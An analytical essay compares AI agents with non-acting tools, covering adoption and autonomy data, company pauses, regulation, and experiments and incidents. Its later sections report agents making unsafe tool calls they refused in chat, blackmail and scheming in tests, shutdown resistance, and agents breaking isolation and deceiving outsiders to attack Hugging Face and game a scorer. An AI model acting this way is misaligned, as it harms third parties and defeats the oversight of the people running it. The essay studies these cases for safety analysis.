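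But a firm can also check only some of its reports. If it checks one in ten, the average review time falls to 3 minutes and output can rise to 20 times the original. It can also hire more reviewers, which raises output, though each report still takes half an hour to check. Some work is slow for reasons other than review, and a week spent approving a five-year drug trial adds only about 0.4% to the total time. The law matters most where each decision has to be fast, as in Gwern's example of high-frequency trading. Firms there can't keep many people in the process, so they have trouble stepping in when the software goes wrong.

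Human reviewers can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from its suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square. He grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to continue.

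### Choosing what to learn

The argument about intelligence starts from the fact that some data are far more informative than others. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest of 1,024 doses at which a drug works. It needs 10 tests if it starts with the middle dose and keeps testing the middle of whichever half remains, but about 680 on average if it tests the doses in random order.

Gwern sees similar choices throughout AI. Networks can learn which parts of an input to focus on and how long to work on a problem. Other programs can select training examples or search for better network designs. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. A program trained only on human games may respond badly to moves so poor that people never play them.

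Most of these choices don't require the kind of agent that worries people. A language model that has only been pretrained selects which words to attend to, but only to predict the next word. The laboratory's halving method is a fixed rule that a technician could follow. Scientist AI's scaffold could also search databases without being that kind of agent.

Gwern's argument is stronger where the necessary data come only from trying things. A collection of random robot-arm movements will probably contain no successful grips, so a model can't learn to grip from it. A system that tries its best guess, sees what happens and tries again can learn. A system can learn to repair a large program the same way, by running it. But learning this way usually means rewarding the system for results, the kind of training that made o3 follow its grader so closely.

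### Can an agent always match a tool?

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose only to communicate, which makes it equivalent to a tool. It can therefore do at least as well as any tool, and better where acting helps. He assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to act, and that it runs long enough to gain more from exploring than it loses.

The proof applies to the best possible agent, since adding options can't make the best option worse. But developers have limited budgets. Suppose a company with $100 million could train a tool that answers 90% of a set of medical questions correctly. If it spent $30 million of that on teaching the system to act, the system might answer only 86% correctly, even though a better agent could exist. Gwern concedes that training an agent can take much more computing power, but expects agents to win in the long run as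 budgets grow.

The agent's goals matter as well. In the example of the bank whose failure became nearly certain when a newspaper published a high forecast, an agent that profits from the failure could match an honest predictor by publishing 0.10, but publishing 0.98 would serve its goal better. Limiting the agent to words doesn't make it equivalent to a tool, because it still chooses the words for their effects. The proof shows that an agent is able to do whatever a tool does, but a customer who needs honest forecasts also has to know whether the agent will provide them.

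### Barak's forklift

Boaz Barak (2023), in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, disputes that intelligence comes from acting. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, so he suggests treating strength as a property of the person and forklift together. In his view, a model trained to predict text is a forklift for intelligence that a person or an AI agent can use. He estimated that prediction accounted for 99.9% of the computing power used to build systems like GPT-4, with other training making up the rest.

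His reason is practical. Training on existing text gives a model trillions of learning steps without waiting for the results of actions. At one second per action, 3.6 trillion steps would take about 114,000 years. A million simulated copies could do them in six weeks, but only if each result arrived within a second, and the results of a business plan or a drug trial take much longer.

Barak accepts that companies will build agents and that tools can't deliver all the same economic benefits, so his reply doesn't dispute the argument from Amdahl's law. He also doesn't claim that the forklift makes the world safe. He thinks that if many agents can draw on the same predictor, a world of competing agents is more likely than one dominated by a single agent, but he says this might not be safer. A commenter adds that competition encourages people to turn predictors into agents.

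The 99.9% figure is out of date. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, companies made little progress in scaling up pretraining after GPT-4 and shifted to large amounts of reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of improvement from later training alone. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that the coding company Cursor used more computing power on reinforcement learning for one model than on pretraining it.

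Prediction may regain some of its importance, because reinforcement learning seems to need a lot of computing power to improve a model. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that developers need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from giving a model 100 times as much computing power while it answers. He expects such increases to become impractical soon. Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, replies that this estimate is based on little data and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient. It adds that reinforcement learning enables models to do tasks they couldn't do before, however much computing power they used while answering.

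Even if Barak is right that most of a model's intelligence comes from prediction, companies compete on what further training adds. Suppose two companies start with similar pretrained models that score 60 on a test, and one uses reinforcement learning to reach 75. Customers will buy the better model, even though prediction still supplies 80% of its score. Companies that sell only advice face the same pressure, since training on outcomes can improve answers as well as actions.

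### How far agents have spread

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June for the consulting firm McKinsey. In companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their company was scaling up its use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. In smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. The share of respondents who said AI had added anything to their company's operating profit was also unchanged, at 37%. About a fifth said running costs limited their use of AI.

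The question about profit covered all kinds of AI, so agents might be profitable even if other uses are not. But if companies with agents were already driving those without them out of the market, more respondents would probably report a profit. Large companies seem to be adopting agents partly because they expect them to be profitable later.

Agents can also finish longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated this length at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. It later cut its figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the most that METR's tasks could measure reliably.

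Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and people may still carefully review the code a model writes. Coding agents are also spreading outside AI companies. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025.

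### How much autonomy people grant

Users give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, at least by METR's measure. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic (2026) examined how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it stopped or somebody interrupted it. Half of these stretches lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from 25 minutes in late September 2025. METR's hours describe how long a person would need, not how long the model runs, so the two aren't directly comparable.

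People give agents more autonomy as they gain experience with them. New users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They have partly replaced approving actions in advance with watching and intervening, which works for mistakes they can undo but not for irreversible ones, such as deleting a database.

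Human involvement is also lower on harder work. Anthropic estimates that when other companies' software acts through Claude, humans have some involvement in 87% of actions on very simple tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Step-by-step approval becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The estimates rely on Claude's own classifications, and Anthropic can't see every check its customers carry out.

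Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives evidence that users' approval of commands had often become a formality. Users approved 97% of requests to run a command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and showed each one a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 13.6% caught it, and the rate was about 5% among those who had already seen at least 50 requests. An automated guardrail caught 89% of the same commands.

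The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. But the gap is large, which suggests that an agent with a good guardrail may be both faster and safer than a tool whose user approves every small step. People do better with bigger decisions. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. Checking fewer, larger decisions would also take less time, although a bad plan that gets through can do more damage than a single bad command.

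Since August 2026, the guardrail has replaced these requests by default on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) attributes the change to human review becoming the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel, as Amdahl's law would suggest. Teams that adopted the new mode submitted about 25% more code changes. If dropping the requests caused the whole increase, the requests had been taking a fifth of the working time (1/0.8 = 1.25). But the teams that switched may already have been busier.

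### When companies hold back

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026 despite competition. OpenAI announced in August that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and running of its most capable models with tools. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer.

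These decisions show that a leading company can give up time and revenue when it sees a danger in its own agents. OpenAI's September pause also targeted tool use, so companies can distinguish between answering and acting in practice. But none of the companies switched to selling non-agents. The pauses followed incidents and were meant to last until better safeguards were ready, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since succeeded the shelved model.

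Companies are less willing to promise such restraint in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The news site Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This is compatible with the summer's pauses, because a company loses little ground by pausing for a few weeks, particularly when its main rival is pausing too, but could lose the whole market by keeping an unconditional pledge.

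If only one company stops selling agents, the danger might not fall much. Suppose four companies each have a quarter of the market for agents, and one stops selling them. If four fifths of its customers move to the other three, total use of agents falls by only 5%. If all four stop together and a fifth of all customers switch to freely available models, total use falls by 80%.

Customers are asking for guardrails. Anthropic says the payroll company Gusto adopted Anthropic's automated guardrail because engineers there had been tempted to switch off permission checks altogether. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since then have included a blocked action. Anthropic estimates that 80% of the actions agents take through its models come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A guardrail is easier to sell than a non-agent because it lets the customer keep the agent,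 so this demand helps Scientist AI much more as a guardrail for agents than as a replacement for them.

### Restricting agents by agreement or law

A shared rule might let companies hold back together if competition prevents any of them from doing so alone. Mitchell and colleagues, who would rule out only fully autonomous agents, call for wide use of their levels of autonomy, reliable ways for people to override an agent, and new methods to verify that it stays within its limits. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

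The false alarm is a good argument for human control of rare decisions with enormous stakes, when trained staff have independent evidence to check. It is a weaker argument for requiring human approval in general, because Anthropic's testers had no such evidence and missed most of the dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues also find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. That claim is hard to defend now that many companies pay for agents that write and run their own code. The benefits of a ban would have to outweigh those companies' losses, and the companies would have a reason to argue for a narrow definition of what it covers.

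The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a different boundary in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that people can get most of the benefits of AI from systems with only one or two of these. He would limit the computing power used to train and run AI, and hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three. His proposal would still allow a highly intelligent system that only gives advice, or a narrow system that designs drugs better than humans can.

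Limits on computing power are easier to enforce than limits on autonomy, because advanced chips are expensive and few companies make them. But turning a general adviser into an agent takes only a few lines of code that run it in a loop, and hardly any extra computing power, so a limit loose enough to allow the adviser would also allow the agent. Strict liability partly makes up for this by giving companies a financial reason to keep a system from acting, but it does little to deter someone who can't pay for the damage or can't be identified.

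The calls to slow down in 2026 mostly concern the pace of AI in general. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors.

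A slower pace would give people more time to test agents and develop guardrails. It would not make tools or predictors more competitive, since it would slow their development too. Evaluators inside the companies could still make it more practical to restrict agents later, because they could check how developers train a system and what permissions they give it.

Promises to keep people in control can also weaken under pressure. Gwern recounts that the US military long insisted it would never use fully autonomous drones, but that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could audit only after the event. Restrictions may last longer if someone other than the agent's owner enforces them. For example, a bank could refuse any large payment that no person has signed for, whichever model requested it and even if the customer didn't want to wait.

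## What tests, incidents and misuse show

Rules that restrict agents would be easier to justify if people knew how much danger the ability to act adds. The most direct test is to run the same model with and without tools, memory or supervision, and count what goes wrong. Since 2025, researchers have published several such comparisons for tools and a careful one for memory. It is much harder to find a study that varies only how long an agent works unsupervised, or one that measures harm against the useful work done.

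### The same model with and without tools

*Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (2025) compared a language model with a web-browsing agent built on it. Given the same malicious instructions, the model alone refused every time, while the agent completed 33.3% of the tasks. Sometimes the agent refused at first and then went ahead. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a larger difference for a browsing agent based on GPT-4o, which pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours that the model refused in chat. But people had rewritten the prompts for the agent, so its browsing tools may not explain the whole difference.

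In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five freely available models on requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote two versions of each harmful request, one for a chat without tools and one for a model with five relevant tools, such as one that changes a student's grade. A program checked every tool call against a list of forbidden actions. The main measure is how often a model made an unsafe tool call on requests it had refused in chat. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, and with tools it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those, or 52%. The lowest rate was 10%, for Command R 7B, which rarely called a tool for any harmful request.

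The wording differed here too, because the second version of each request mentioned the tools. A model might have refused one wording and accepted the other even if it had no tools in either case. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing what a model writes with what it does in the same turn, in response to a single prompt. Across seven models, 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a genuine refusal in the text.

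*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two older models on transfers for a simulated bank. The rules set a limit of $1,000 per transfer and forbade splitting a larger sum. In one example, a model refused in chat to move $2,000, but with a transfer tool it sent $1,000 twice. With tools, Llama 3.1 broke the rules in 12% to 85% of cases and Mistral 7B in 0% to 76%, depending on the type of scenario. A model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer, so part of the difference between chat and tool use comes from how the study measured violations. Mistral 7B also gave rule-breaking advice in 18% of cases in two of the chat scenarios.

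Most of these results concern misuse or simple rule-breaking, and don't show that a model has a goal of its own. A likely explanation is that developers have mostly trained models to refuse in words. Gupta and colleagues found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the signal prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then called no tool at all.

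Developers can narrow the gap between what a model refuses in chat and what it does with tools. Explicit safety instructions cut Gemma 3 27B's rate of unsafe tool calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3%, but Qwen3-14B's only from 63% to 39%. *Before Retrieval Begins* also reports that training on written refusals sometimes carried over to tool calls, though not cleanly in every model. Until developers close the gap, a model's refusals in chat are poor evidence of how it will behave as an agent.

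### Adding memory or safeguards

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested memory by having Claude models do small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The model then wrote a note for future sessions, which the researchers loaded into a new session with a much more serious simulated task, such as changing the account for a large payment.

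Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check in fewer than 1% of these tasks. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task. Giving the models the original conversation instead of the notes had a smaller effect. Another model judged 93% of the notes to be broader than what the user had said, typically because a remark about one chore had become a standing rule.

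The tools were the same with and without notes, and nobody had asked for anything harmful, so memory alone made the difference. Memory also affected the model's advice. After users complained that lenient feedback had let errors through, Opus 4.7's notes led it to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. An oracle that remembers its users could have the same problem.

The software around a model can also make it safer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how readily a model attacks the computer systems around it during a hacking exercise. Running the model with ChatGPT's normal software and standing instructions could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI is reporting on its own product, and the figure doesn't separate the software's effect from that of the instructions. Still, the result suggests that two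 agents built on the same model can differ in risk as much as an agent and a chatbot do.

### Tests that give an agent a motive

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies access to email at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's plans, every model behaved safely. The models could still send email, so the change in behavior came from removing their reasons to misuse it.

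Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, used 400 scenarios in which an agent has a harmless task that it can finish honestly. They varied whether the agent also faced a threat, monitoring, a long-term goal such as self-preservation, or a hint about how to pursue that goal. In the five older models they tested, adding the long-term goal increased scheming (covertly pursuing a misaligned goal) the most. Hints mainly helped the agents act on their plans.

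This supports the view that goals matter as well as affordances. But the rates don't measure how often agents scheme in practice, because Ruan and colleagues supplied the goals and kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed.

Elstner, who worked on another study of scheming, reports that agents hardly ever schemed by default. Prompts designed to encourage agency and goal-directedness could make scheming common, but instructions taken from real products rarely did. In one set-up, removing a single tool cut the scheming rate from 59% to 7%, yet with no tools at all it was 63%. An agent firmly pursuing a goal would probably behave more consistently. Monitoring didn't reliably reduce scheming, and in both studies it sometimes increased it.

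Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems and tested whether they would allow themselves to be shut down partway through. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that resisting did no significant harm in this test, and that the results for most of the other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

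The test also doesn't show why the models resisted. Resisting shutdown would help a model whose only goal is to finish the problems, just as it would help one with a goal of surviving. Researchers could distinguish the two by shutting the model down after the last problem, when resisting would serve only the goal of surviving.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that both relied too much on anecdotes and invited motivated reasoning. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) says that many of the experiments don't resemble real use, though it still finds the behaviour concerning. A model may also treat a melodramatic scenario as fiction and play its part. That doesn't fully explain the blackmail, because Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it wrote that the situation seemed real, but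 only 7% of the time when it wrote that it seemed to be a test. *AutoHoney* tries to make tests more realistic by placing opportunities to scheme in real codebases. In the summer of 2026, agents also did serious things that nobody had scripted.

### Nineteen actions on the open internet

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. AISI found them in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models.

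In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and isn't sure how far the agent understood that the people it was dealing with were real.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes its behaviour mainly to persistence on a hard task. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. The 10 runs weren't fully independent, because later agents found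 and reused accounts left by an earlier one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were also working on a hacking test when they attacked Hugging Face that month. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

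The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. They had worked out how to produce the required answers, but believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They sought data held by Hugging Face that might show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The agents' behaviour depended on how they believed they would be scored, as did that of o3, which broke promises when it believed its grader would reward this.

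Impossible tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI reports that the agents rarely gave up, and that some took greater risks as they spent more effort on reasoning. It also found that training had reinforced elaborate cheating, which had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

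The agents also picked up goals from one another. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and other means of access for the group. Others ran experiments that might help the rest, at the risk of failing their own tasks. A few refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical", but METR found that many joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task. The rules gave each agent a limited task, but the limits depended on isolation that the agents could break.

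The investigation had limits. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the main model themselves, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

### What each harm required

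The table separates three factors that contributed to these failures. "Goal-directed" here means the system kept working towards an outcome over many steps, rather than just carrying out one harmful request.

| Failure | Affordance it needed | Goal-directed? | Misconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden bank transfers | A transfer tool | Slightly | None needed |
| Skipping checks after a memory note | Tools that make irreversible changes | Slightly | None needed, but the note was too broad |
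| Blackmail in Anthropic's test | Email | Yes | None, as researchers designed the conflict |
| False identities in the AISI test | Open internet access | Yes | Faulty instructions in some runs |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Shared software with a route to the internet | Yes | Impossible tasks and weak isolation |

All five failures depended on an AI system's ability to take actions, so a system that could only show its answers to a person could not have caused them directly. A person might still have followed its harmful advice, but hundreds of reviewers would have had to approve an attack on Hugging Face, and some would surely have noticed what they were approving.

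Removing goal-directedness but keeping the tools would probably have prevented the two incidents on real computer networks, because both required agents to keep looking for new routes after the obvious ones failed. It would have done less to prevent the bank transfers, because a predictor whose scaffold carries out the actions it predicts could split a payment just as easily as an agent trained on results.

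Better configuration would have prevented some of the harm without removing the agents. OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But misconfiguration doesn't explain why agents given an impossible test attacked another company. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI judged the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

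### Harm that needs no agent

AI systems can cause some harms through words alone. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Raising money isn't the same as changing someone's politics, but a company can run thousands of these AI conversations at once, while a canvasser can hold only one.

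A chatbot told to raise money pursues a goal, if only for one conversation. It changes its arguments when the listener objects, so it has some agency by the causal test. But training a system only to predict would not remove the danger. A campaign could ask a pure predictor how a particular voter would respond to each of 1,000 letters, then send the one with the best predicted response. The campaign would be selecting a letter for its power to persuade, even though the predictor had no goal of influencing the election.

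The evidence on novices and biological weapons is less alarming. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, novices attempted a series of tasks in a biology laboratory. Of those who could use AI, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those who could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The practical skills were probably hard to learn from text, so an AI adviser could contribute less because it relied on a person to do the laboratory work.

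AI may still help despite this result. Success was so rare in both groups that a trial would need about 350 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6% to 12%. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and it provides little evidence about experts, who already have the practical skills and may lack only an idea or a calculation.

Narrow scientific models might help experts more. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) reported that a drug-design program generated thousands of toxic molecules within hours after researchers set it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. Biological design models raise the same concern, because predicting how a change will affect a protein is useful for both healing and harm. The concern applies even though such models don't converse, plan or act. Turning a design into a weapon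 still takes materials, equipment and skill, so a list of candidates doesn't show how much the danger has grown.

### A safe tool with a dangerous user

These cases support a broader argument against relying on non-agents:

1. A system with no goals of its own serves whoever controls it.
2. Some of those people want to hurt others or to hold power without their consent.
3. Until now they have needed many helpers, who can refuse, leak or make mistakes.
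4. AI can replace some of those helpers.
5. A perfectly safe tool can therefore make a catastrophe more likely.

Suppose a government wants to find 1,000 protest organisers in a population of 10 million. If police question people at random, they will question 10,000 for every organiser they find. If a predictor names 5,000 suspects, 500 of whom are organisers, police will question only 10 people for every organiser they find. The predictor gives honest answers, has no goals and takes no actions, but it aids repression by letting police find half of the organisers with about a thousandth of the questioning.

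One reply is that agents would help the government even more. Police officers would still have to arrest the people on the predictor's list, and they might refuse. With an agent that could also freeze bank accounts, block travel and control drones, the government would need fewer people to cooperate. The fourth premise is therefore weaker for tools than for agents, and the argument is not a reason to prefer agents.

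Misuse risk reduces the benefit of switching from agents to tools. Suppose an agent carries 5 units of risk from misalignment and 5 from misuse, while an adviser carries 0.5 and 4. The adviser has a tenth of the agent's misalignment risk, but its total risk is 4.5 units compared with the agent's 10, so it is only about 2.2 times safer overall. If people trusted the adviser enough to use it three times as often, its total risk would triple to 13.5, more than the agent's.

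Another reply is that companies can refuse dangerous customers and screen the model's answers, but they can do neither once other people have copies of the weights. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests keeps some protection when copied, though people can train it away. A pure predictor has no such protection because it has no preference about how people use its answers. The experiments with tools suggest that this disadvantage of systems without values is modest for now, since many of today's models use tools to carry out requests that they refuse in words.

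Another way to counter concentration of power is to give many people access to the same tool. If officials used a predictor to look for dissidents, journalists could use it to uncover corruption. Wide access helps when defence is about as easy as attack, but works badly for weapons that a single user can release. The best access policy may therefore differ between a persuasive chatbot and a biological design model, even if neither is an agent.

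### Why agents appear in most incident reports

Agents feature in most of the serious incidents of 2026, but this doesn't by itself show that agency was the cause. The models that companies run as agents are usually also their most capable, and developers have trained them most heavily on results. In Schlatter and colleagues' experiment, the three most capable of the 13 models resisted shutdown most. A less capable model may look safer only because it can't carry out a harmful plan, and a very capable predictor wouldn't be safe in this way.

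Agents also face the most dangerous tests. AISI and OpenAI were measuring hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and they kept detailed, searchable records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Nobody keeps a comparable record of people misled by chatbots, partly because each case is small and the harm happens after the conversation ends.

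Incident counts also depend on how much each type of system is used. If agents cause 10 serious incidents in 10 million tasks and chatbots cause 1 in 1 million, agents appear in ten times as many reports although both have the same rate. But an incident rate measured in ordinary use may understate what an agent would do without safeguards, because companies put more safeguards on systems they consider dangerous.

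Researchers could remove much of this uncertainty by testing the same model on the same useful tasks in several setups. The model would only advise in the first, act with approval at each step in the second, and act alone in the third, with and without memory in each. Researchers would count harmful attempts as well as completed harms, and record the hours people spent on each task. They would then repeat the experiment with a version of the model saved before it was trained on outcomes, to separate the effects of the model's goals from the effects of what each setup allows it to do.
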